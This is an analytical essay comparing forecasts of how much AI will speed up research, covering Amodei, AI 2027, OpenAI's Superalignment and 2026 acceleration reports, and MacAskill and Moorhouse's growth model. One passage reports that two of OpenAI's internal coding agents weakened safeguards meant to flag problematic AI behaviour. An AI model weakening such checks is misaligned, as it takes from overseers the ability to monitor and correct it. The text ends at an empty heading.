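# How much AI is supposed to speed up research: the numbers in developer plans and safety essays

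## What a claim about faster research states

AI companies and writers on AI safety often forecast how much faster research will go once AI systems do a large share of it. Some forecasts are about science in general, some about the development of AI itself, and others about alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Each forecast is usually given as a single number, which means little unless the reader knows what is speeding up and what it is being compared with.

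In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers, but faster and more numerous, would make AI algorithms improve 25 times faster. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a new team a four-year goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people).

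| Claim | What speeds up | Compared with | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| A century of biology in a decade (Amodei) | Discoveries and treatments | Human biologists working without AI | 5 to 10 years, starting when "powerful AI" arrives |
| 25x (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | AI algorithms at one leading company, with compute nearly fixed | The same company without AI models from after 2024 | None: it is a pace at one moment |
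| Alignment in four years (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | July 2023 to July 2027 |

Nobody can rank these numbers as they stand. OpenAI's goal does not include a speed-up, and calculating one requires an estimate of how long people would take to solve alignment without AI, which OpenAI did not give. If they would take 40 years, research has to run at ten times its unaided pace on average to meet OpenAI's four-year deadline, but if they would take six, one and a half times is enough.

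### Why safety plans need a speed-up

OpenAI's plan was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align stronger systems step by step. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the team's two leaders, adds the important condition that the automated researcher must be trustworthy. The reasoning is that people will not be able to supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so training methods that depend on human judgement will eventually stop working. Better methods are needed before then, and people may not have time to find them alone.

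In many safety plans, early AI systems, which people can still check and have some reason to trust, do much of the alignment research before anyone builds systems that people cannot check. Whether such a plan can work depends on how much research can be done before then. Suppose a developer has one year of lead time, meaning calendar time to spend on safety before more capable AI exists. If AI triples the pace of alignment research, the developer gets three years' worth of research in that year. At 30x, it gets thirty years' worth. The same AI systems can also speed up capabilities research, which makes AI more capable, and so shorten the lead time.

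### Progress, labour and the baseline

The progress multiplier is how many times faster a field advances with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland define theirs as the number of weeks a company would need without post-2024 AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with that AI. If it would need five weeks, the multiplier is 5x.

People often quote a labour speed-up as though it were the same thing. A labour speed-up is how many times more research work gets done, and it is usually the larger number, because extra work does not bring extra compute (computing power) to run experiments on. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety research group, offers a conversion. It models the pace of algorithmic progress as

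$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is the labour speed-up and $C$ the growth in compute for experiments. If everyone at the company works four times as fast and compute stays put, algorithms improve about 2.15 times faster. The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and with those the same fourfold speed-up gives anything from 1.5x to 2.6x.

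Even the labour figure can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a poll, research staff estimated that their output was about four times what it would be without AI. The document also describes over 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have done this work without Claude, so it did not save Anthropic four years of labour.

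Another part of the claim is the baseline, the rate of progress without AI against which the speed-up is measured. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a workforce that keeps growing at past rates, rather than the staff a company currently has. Otherwise, a company could raise its multiplier without any change in its AI by firing the people whom AI had made redundant, because the imaginary company without AI would then slow down.

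Other claims compare the current pace of progress with the recent past, which is easier to measure than a comparison with research done without AI. The main example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3x to 3x. That is not quite a progress multiplier of 2x. Researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, which would make the true multiplier higher. But METR also thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, not all of it, which would make the multiplier lower.

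### Adding up years of progress

A multiplier is like a speed, and years of progress are like a distance. To get the distance, one adds up the multiplier $m$ over calendar time:

$$\text{years of progress} = \int_0^T m(t)\,dt$$

Six months at 5x give 2.5 years of progress. Three more months at 20x give another 5. That makes 7.5 years of progress in nine months, an average of 10x. (Diminishing returns to research are already in the unit, since they would slow unaided people too.)

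Two thirds of the total comes from the last three months. A developer who loses those months, say because a competitor builds stronger AI sooner, gets 2.5 years of progress instead of 7.5. The most productive months are also when the AI doing the work is most capable and probably hardest to check, which complicates a safety plan.

Some research has to happen in sequence, and adding researchers does not shorten this serial research time. Amodei gives the standard examples from biology: cells and animals develop at their own speed, and many experiments need the result of the one before. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, yet very sceptical of 100 years in one year. Both are speedups of 100x or more, but they differ because experiments impose a delay that no amount of intelligence removes. A decade leaves time for such delays while a great deal of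 work goes on in parallel, but a single year may not leave time for the second experiment.

The distinction matters for AI research too, since AI systems can supply labour by working faster than people or by running as many copies. Redwood Research considers a company whose staff works $X$ times as fast much better off than one with $X$ times the staff, though how much better is unclear. The discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a post about imaginary companies with different amounts of staff, time and compute, mentions an exponent of 0.4 as about the harshest penalty for parallel work that its author had heard of. On that figure, thirty times as many researchers would get about as much done as the original staff working four times as fast.

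### Amdahl's law

By Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, the part of a job that does not speed up limits the speed-up of the whole. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and AI makes it 100 times faster. Out of every 100 hours of research, the 40 spent on coding shrink to 0.4 and the other 60 stay the same. The work now takes 60.4 hours, so research is about 1.7 times faster. Instantaneous coding would still leave 60 hours, which also rounds to 1.7 times faster. Making coding just 10 times faster would already make research about 1.6 times faster.

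Amdahl's law makes large multipliers hard to reach. A 25x speedup is possible only if no more than 4% of the original work keeps its old pace. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supposes that AI research consists of some 200 activities and that AI doesn't help much with ten of them. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can never go more than 100 times faster. Anthropic describes a similar bottleneck in its own work, where human review will limit how fast the work goes if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

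Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that research is not a fixed list of tasks. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to speed it up, the formula limits the overall speedup to 2x. But an AI with much better judgement about which experiments to run would need fewer of them, and could easily beat 2x. This seems right as far as it goes, and their own estimate depends on it. They expect coding to be about 100 times faster at the stage where they put the multiplier at 5x. The formula alone would give 5x only if coding took up about 80% of research time. They instead assume that researchers would use the faster coding to save compute, for instance by running smaller experiments and catching bugs before a run starts. They call the resulting 5x "just a guess".

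The other reply, also from the comments under the LessWrong post, is that AI which does everything a researcher does leaves no human task to hold things up. Only compute remains as a constraint, so a sceptic has to argue about compute directly. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, a follow-up by the post's author, concedes some misunderstandings about what AI 2027 means by a superhuman AI researcher, though the author still has trouble accepting the very high multipliers. Amdahl's law is a serious problem for anyone who claims a large speed-up from AI that automates coding and little else. Using it against full automation requires a separate argument that experiments take compute and time which better choices cannot save.

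### Faster algorithms and faster AI progress

AI improves for two reasons. Developers use more compute, and they find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. Most of the multipliers in forecasts of AI research cover only the algorithms. If half of progress comes from each source, and AI makes algorithmic progress ten times faster while compute grows as before, then overall progress is

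$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$$

times as fast. It is easy to confuse this with Amdahl's law, but the slow half does much less damage here. Under Amdahl's law the fast half of a job has to wait for the slow half, and the total can never pass 2x. Algorithms and compute each add their own contribution, so if algorithmic progress went 100 times faster, overall progress would still go 50.5 times faster.

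Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, estimate that algorithms account for half of AI progress. Redwood Research puts the share at two thirds, so the same 10x speedup in algorithmic progress would make overall progress 7x faster. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests a share of perhaps 60% to 80%, which would give an overall speedup of between 6.4x and 8.2x.

"10x" here means ten times the usual pace of research, which is a much bigger change than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a tenfold efficiency gain takes about 15 months without any acceleration.

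*My picture of the present in AI* puts the speedup from AI at 1.6x for engineers and 1.15x or 1.2x for AI progress as a whole. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of AI progress.

### Three checks on any such claim

Some claims about faster research fail on their own terms, whatever one thinks about the future of AI. Three questions bring this out.

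1. Does the document's own arithmetic hold? The years of progress should match the multiplier added up over the calendar time. A plan that expects ten years of research from a 5x multiplier needs two years to get it.

2. Do its dates fit its authors' forecast for AI? AI 2027 has AI doing the work of the best human coders in March 2027. According to *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, the lead author's median for that milestone was early 2028 when the scenario came out. One of the forecasters defended the earlier date on the ground that each author's single most likely year was roughly 2027. That is a fair choice for a story, but a safety plan that borrows the story's dates inherits a schedule faster than the lead author's median.

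3. Does the AI that a plan relies on arrive before the plan's deadline? OpenAI's four years run out in July 2027. An automated alignment researcher that started work in January 2027 and made research ten times faster would supply five years of progress by then. If it started in August 2027 it would supply none.

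## OpenAI's dated targets: alignment in four years and an automated researcher by 2028

OpenAI announced its four-year goal on 5 July 2023, together with a new team called Superalignment. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran OpenAI's alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, for use over the four years. The goal covered only the technical side of alignment, while other staff continued to work on misuse, economic disruption and bias.

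According to a footnote, success means producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This is a demanding test, and people outside the company would judge whether it has been met.

The idea of an automated alignment researcher was older than the team. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), training AI to do alignment research was already one of the main lines of work of Leike's previous team, most of which moved into the new one. But OpenAI had to make the automated researcher trustworthy before it could be of help. It first needed a way to train AI on tasks whose results people find hard to judge, and proposed using other AI systems to help judge them. It would then search the trained model for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately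 train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

Research before the automated researcher starts work proceeds at close to the unaided pace. If alignment would take people 40 years and the automated researcher starts three years into the four-year plan, 37 years of research remain for the final year, which requires a 37x speed-up.

### Why four years

OpenAI gave reasons for urgency and optimism, but none of them implies a deadline of four years in particular. It saw the problem as urgent because superintelligence could arrive "this decade". A solution in July 2027 would come about two and a half years before the decade ended, which may be why OpenAI chose that deadline, though it did not say so in the announcement.

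OpenAI was hopeful because many ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments, researchers had increasingly useful ways to measure progress, and they could study many of the problems on existing models. These are reasons to think alignment is tractable, but they would support a target of three years or ten about equally well. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success.

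The compute pledge was a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the company's total would shrink if OpenAI kept buying more, as it expected to. If the total doubled every year, the same chips would make up only 2.5% of it by July 2026. The pledge was still large by the standards of alignment research at the time, and Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

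The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. People familiar with its work told *Fortune* that it never received close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The four-year plan never got a proper trial, so its failure is little evidence of whether alignment research can go that fast. It does show that a company can announce a share of compute for safety and then not deliver it.

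### A decade of research in a year, or a month

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a much larger speed-up in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that if researchers can do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", the pace of progress will obviously be very different.

Doing a decade of research in a year means a progress multiplier of 10x, sustained for the whole year, and doing it in a month means 120x. Altman did not predict either rate, because his sentence starts with "if" and has no date or probability. Its conclusion is also true by definition. The surrounding sentences show that he meant AI research, such as the search for better algorithms and new kinds of computing hardware.

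It is odd to put a year and a month side by side like this, because doing a decade of research in a year takes a 10x speed-up, while doing it in a month takes 120x. By Amdahl's law, a 10x speed-up is possible only if less than a tenth of the work keeps its old pace, and a 120x speed-up only if less than a hundredth does. Training runs for the largest models have usually lasted months, so a decade of research in one month would have to do without them and learn nearly everything from small experiments and theory.

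Altman's only figure for the speed-up so far is that scientists say they are "two or three times more productive" than before AI. This is at best a labour speed-up, and it relies on unnamed scientists' accounts of their own work. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman was describing researchers who use AI to build better AI, not yet fully automated self-improvement. Altman called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems are then better at making the next round of improvements.

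### An intern by September 2026, a researcher by March 2028

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, said OpenAI was aiming for an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The definitions were loose at that point. The Decoder described the intern as a system designed to significantly accelerate human research, and the researcher as one that can run independent research projects. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* describes the researcher as a system capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Altman was more careful than the headlines, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him calling the September date "plausible". His stated goal for the researcher, in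 TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, was to have one by March 2028 "and define what that means".

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The researcher, still due in March 2028, is a system that can advance both deep learning (the kind of machine learning behind today's AI) and alignment under human supervision, "enabling iterative improvements".

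OpenAI defines the intern by what the system can do, without setting a success rate. The missing rate matters because agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) still fail at much shorter jobs. OpenAI later reported that in October, agents succeeded unaided on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. In the six months before the September report, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of that length. These figures don't contradict the claim, since human interns also need direction and sometimes fail. But "can carry out" is an easier test than the 2025 description, which said the intern would significantly accelerate human research. OpenAI reports a "broader impression" among its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research, but doesn't give a figure for how much.

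### What OpenAI measured in 2026

OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. The two reports contain a lot of data on how its researchers use AI. These are the figures closest to a speed-up:

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Mid-August 2026 | Hours for which agents ran, in units of eight |
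| 23%, rising to 46% | March to October 2026 | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents completed unaided |
| 13%, rising to 35% | March to October 2026 | The same for tasks of four to eight human hours |
| 79% and 25% | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | Unaided success at monitoring training runs, and at writing code that serves models |
| 30% of compute, or 40% of headcount | Autumn 2026 | What the median researcher in a survey would give up to keep the best agents |

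OpenAI added up how long coding agents ran across its research organisation, in agent-workdays, and compared the total with the working time of its staff. Someone who starts four agents and lets each run for six hours has used three agent-workdays, even if none of them produces anything useful. The figure can fall when agents get better, because a faster model spends less time on the same job. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly says that the resulting figure, 3.1, measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

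If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI would be getting 4.1 times as much research work done. On Redwood Research's formula, with compute for experiments held fixed, algorithms would then improve about 2.2 times as fast. If an agent-workday were worth a quarter of a human one, they would improve 1.4 times as fast. An agent-workday could also be worth more than a human one, since agents write code much faster than people do, and runtime alone doesn't show which value is right.

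The number has probably risen since August. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day for October. OpenAI may have counted the two figures differently, so the difference between them is not a reliable growth rate.

**Success rates.** For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task in researchers' sessions with agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Excluding them could make the agents look more successful than they were, because research with an unclear outcome often needs the most judgement.

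The figures of 23% and 46% come from the November report, which used an updated method and counted only successes without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents over those months, so the rise does not measure how much the models improved. The bias could go either way, because researchers learn which tasks agents do well, which raises the success rate, but also trust better agents with harder tasks, which lowers it.

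Even a perfectly measured success rate is not a speed-up, because the time saved also depends on what delegation costs. Take ten tasks that would each take a researcher three hours, or 30 hours in all. The researcher gives them all to agents, spends an hour on each to write instructions and check the result, and then does the failed ones by hand. With a success rate of 46%, the whole batch takes 26.2 hours, a speed-up of 1.15x. If instructions and checking take only 15 minutes per task, it takes 18.7 hours, which is 1.6x. With the March success rate of 23% and an hour of overhead per task, the batch would take 33.1 hours, and the researcher would have done better without the agents. (The example ignores failed attempts that are still of some use.)

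Agents did far better at watching training runs for problems than at writing the code that runs finished models for users. This gap doesn't show up in an average success rate, but it matters when a project needs both kinds of work. If success at the two tasks were independent, agents would complete both unaided only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck for research as a whole, and says compute may become a tighter limit. In September it wrote that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its measurements of agent use. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers interviewed for the November report also criticised agents' research judgement and credited people with a sample of the ideas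 behind the model GPT-6 Astra. That may be changing fast, as the same researchers said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped to produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

In a survey, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep access to the best agents for three months. The result is the only one of these figures that compares research with agents to research without them, as a progress multiplier does.

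If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents, then agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. Redwood Research's formula turns that into algorithmic progress about 1.3 times as fast. The answer about compute gives a slightly lower result, since a team that can do without 30% of its compute is progressing about 1.2 times as fast because of its agents. The two answers agree if labour matters a little less than in Redwood Research's central guess, with an exponent of roughly 0.4 instead of 0.55, which makes progress about 1.2 times as fast.

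This is a rough calculation based on a hypothetical question. People may misjudge how they would cope without agents, and some may have imagined going back to weaker agents rather than to none. Staff at a company that sells agents may also overrate them. But a multiplier of 1.2x or 1.3x is consistent with heavy use of agents, and it is far below the tenfold speed-up in Altman's essay.

OpenAI also counted experiments per active experimenter. The number reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown significantly, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. Spending is even harder to interpret. The median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and EconoTimes lists a shift to more expensive models as one possible reason.

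### Do the dates fit?

OpenAI set its four-year alignment target in July 2023, so the deadline is July 2027, eight months before the company expects to have an automated AI researcher. If the alignment plan needs that system, OpenAI will miss the deadline.

An automated alignment researcher might not have to wait for the system due in March 2028. In 2023 OpenAI wanted only a "roughly human-level" researcher for one field, and the intern has existed since September 2026, which was ten months before the four-year deadline. If alignment research went at its unaided pace for the first 38 months and 1.3 times as fast for the last ten, the four years would yield about 4.25 years of progress. If it went twice as fast in those ten months, the total would be about 4.8 years. Either way, OpenAI could meet its original goal only if people could have solved alignment in about five years without AI.

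The other date, March 2028, is harder to check because the definition is vague, but the November success rates allow a crude extrapolation. If success rose steadily from March to October, agents reached any given success rate on tasks of four to eight hours a little over three months after reaching it on tasks of two to four hours. At that pace, the length of the tasks they complete at a given success rate would double about five more times in the 17 months from October 2026 to March 2028. Agents would then complete, unaided, about a third of the tasks that take a person three to six weeks.

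That might count as delivering on larger research projects, but a researcher who fails two times out of three needs a lot of checking. The results are much less favourable at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths at 80% success in OpenAI's internal data with the lengths people project from METR's tests, and finds that the projected tasks are 33 times longer. It also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

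Part of this gap arises because benchmark tasks need clear instructions and a way to score the answer, while a researcher may give an agent a half-specified task and judge the result by whether it helps. The work inside OpenAI is closer to what an automated researcher would have to do, so Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt the March 2028 target. The comparison is not decisive, because researchers give agents different work as the agents improve, and a few months is a short time to measure a trend.

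### Whether OpenAI knows how to align self-improving AI

OpenAI has a date for the automated researcher but gives none for solving alignment. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published the month after the livestream, it wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly, and that this requires more technical work. OpenAI is more direct in its September 2026 report, where it writes that it does "not yet know how" to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems, and that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities.

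OpenAI still expects, as it hoped in 2023, that an automated AI researcher can also do safety or alignment research. But the Superalignment team wanted an automated researcher for alignment, while the system due in 2028 is meant for both alignment and capabilities. If it speeds up both at the same time, alignment research gets no head start unless OpenAI creates one, by giving alignment more of the agents' time or by holding back the next model.

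OpenAI appears to be putting more effort into safety. Contributions to safety and alignment, which it tallies in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI links this to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The tally is a rough measure of where people direct their effort and doesn't measure how much faster alignment research got.

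OpenAI has also slowed down on occasion. After the July incident, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra, its strongest model, and the computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. Restricting one model can delay that model's progress, but other capabilities research continues, and the freed computing power goes to alignment only if someone assigns it there.

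Leike made it a condition in 2023 that people be able to trust the automated alignment researcher. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A system that does this cannot be left to run alignment research with little supervision, however many agent-workdays it supplies, and the time people spend checking its work reduces the speed-up.

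Pachocki, the chief scientist responsible for the 2028 target, seems worried too. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki published an essay alongside the September figures arguing that faster AI progress is creating new dangers. He called for voluntary slowdowns by AI companies and mandatory safety rules.

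## A century of science in a decade

While OpenAI's targets are about research on AI, Amodei's prediction is about biology and medicine, where much of the work happens in laboratories and hospitals. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives, and calls this the "compressed 21st century". By "powerful AI" he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

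Amodei argues that powerful AI would do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, directing people or robots to run them, and inventing new ways to measure things. He expects this to produce better data, in response to biologists who often object that AI can analyse data but can't improve bad data.

### Why ten times

Amodei estimates that biology gets about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Most are methods that other biologists then use, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and new kinds of microscope. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Ten times the usual pace for 5 to 10 years would give 50 to 100 years of progress.

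The tenfold figure is a judgement based on a few observations about past discoveries. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so a lack of money probably wasn't what held discoveries back. Amodei also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, which would let AI pursue many at once.

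CRISPR is good evidence that ideas can go unused for decades. But the example was chosen with hindsight. In the 1980s CRISPR was one of a great many odd features of bacteria, and an AI would have had to pick it out or test a lot of others. The fact that some scientists make several big discoveries is weaker evidence, because a scientist who makes one gets better staff and equipment for the next. All of this supports a large speed-up, but it doesn't show that a factor of ten is more likely than five or twenty.

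Amodei expects a tenfold speedup in major discoveries to speed up all of biology tenfold, because he believes that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them. If major discoveries instead drive half of progress and the other half keeps its old pace, biology speeds up 5.5 times, which gives about 27 to 55 years of progress. His assumption may well hold in the long run, but following up discoveries takes time. As he notes, CRISPR needed constant improvement after its invention before it was safe to use in people.

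Amodei thinks cancer death rates could fall by 95% or more, which is more than a century of progress at the recent pace. The rates have fallen by about 2% a year, which would cut them by 87% in a hundred years and by 95% in almost 150. He also expects human lifespan to double, to about 150, though he grants that nobody may be able to tell within the 5 to 10 years whether it has.

### What holds AI back

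Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days. His list of limits goes beyond the slow experiments that make him doubt a century of progress in one year:

- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. Being cleverer would not help them much, except perhaps to build a bigger accelerator sooner.
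- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that even a huge increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly.
- **People and institutions.** AI that respects the law cannot skip clinical trials, and it cannot make people change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Computation needs a minimum of energy, for example, and nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by replacing slow animal experiments with faster cell experiments. The speed-up would then start low and grow. If biology advanced at three times its unaided pace for the first three years, it would have to average 13 times its unaided pace over the other seven to fit a century of progress into the decade.

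A century of progress in one year would require almost everything to work the first time, including the design of new microscopes and laboratories. Four successive six-month rounds of animal experiments would take two years.

Dario Amodei doubts that still greater intelligence would speed up science much further. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, quotes an interview in which he questions whether a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. He calls this "diminishing returns to intelligence", which is also why he expects self-improving AI to affect science less than one might imagine.

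### The growth argument

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) arrive at a century of progress in a decade for technology as a whole, without looking closely at any one science. They are also concerned with whether institutions could keep up, and point out that at ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

They estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, because running a model of given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year and the computing power for running models grows 2.5 times. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. When they say AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, they are comparing the growth rates, 2,400% and 4%, not the amount of research done. AI's growth adds little to total research effort at first, because AI does little of the research. Once AI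 does as much research as all human researchers together, which they think likely within two decades, total effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

More effort does not bring progress in proportion. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from the economics of growth that includes both effects:

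$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha\, S^{0.75} A^{-2.4}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology $A$, $S$ is research effort, and $\alpha$ is a constant. In the baseline, research effort grows by 4% a year, so technology improves by 1.25% a year.

For progress to become ten times faster immediately, research effort must rise 21.5-fold, since $21.5^{0.75}$ is about 10. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace for a decade, because ideas get harder to find. That growth multiplies effort by another 29, so by the end of the decade it must be about 620 times its original level. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double roughly every year.

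They expect far more than that. In their conservative scenario, the chips used for training stop increasing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. That is a ten-million-fold increase over the decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress. In their aggressive scenario effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion times in all. (The text of the paper once gives the conservative increase as ten billion, but the scenario's own growth rates multiply to ten million.)

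### When thinking is cheap and laboratories are not

The formula above counts only thinking as an input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse correct for this by giving thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical work and equipment a weight of 0.3, because labour makes up about 70% of research spending. If physical work and equipment don't grow, the required increase in thinking rises from about 620-fold to roughly 7,000-fold, which they round up to 10,000. Their conservative scenario supplies a thousand times that increase. It would bring roughly 180 years of progress in the decade under the corrected formula.

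The correction is mild because the formula assumes that more thinking can make up for missing laboratories without limit. In other formulas economists use, one input is a poor substitute for another. With the same 70/30 split and a substitutability of 0.5 (MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula implies 1), even unlimited thinking could raise effective research effort by a factor of only 3.3. Progress would then be about 2.5 times as fast, so a century of it would take 40 years. A tenfold speedup would require at least 6.5 times as much physical work and equipment. Much of the disagreement about a century in a decade depends on which formula is closer to the truth, and they give no direct evidence on this.

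In a footnote, they try a less favorable formula themselves, meant for research in which almost everything that can run in parallel already does, so that experiments done one after another mostly limit progress. The pace of progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress 13 times faster, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". But research reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. The average over the ten years is about seven times, so the decade falls short of a century, with some 70 years of progress, and less if ideas also get harder to find. The aggressive scenario would still pass a century, with an average speedup of about 13 times.

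Their main reply is that AI would use laboratories much better than people do. Because thinking would be so abundant, it would make sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing and designing experiments. Simulations could replace some experiments, and the rewards for building more equipment, and robots to run it, would be very large. I find no flaw in this as an argument for a big improvement, but it applies better to the number of experiments than to their length. An AI that needs a tenth as many experiments would get ten times as much out of a laboratory, but it would still have to wait a year for the results of a year-long mouse study.

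Both works cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a sign of what is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have taken 80 years to match its output from a single year. Biology as a whole did not advance by 80 years in that year, because AlphaFold greatly sped up one task while research still depended on other, slower ones.

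### One number, two claims

Amodei estimates that AI will speed up research to ten times its usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same figure, a century of progress in a decade, as a threshold, and argue that AI will more likely than not pass it, perhaps by a wide margin.

They are also talking about different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse average over all of technology, and think mathematics, computer science and other fields that depend little on experiments could supply a century of progress even if medicine stood still. They name drug development as an area where progress would be less explosive. So they could be right about technology while Amodei is wrong about medicine. (The averaging is itself open to question, as they acknowledge, because a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy.)

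Their formula also shows how much Amodei relies on the quality of AI researchers. A million copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed do the work of 10 to 100 million people, and the world has about ten million human researchers. If all the copies did research, total effort would be 2 to 11 times what it is now, and progress would be 1.7 to 6 times faster. Reaching ten times immediately would take more copies or better researchers. Amodei is counting on better researchers, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports him somewhat by noting that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

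### Trials and approval

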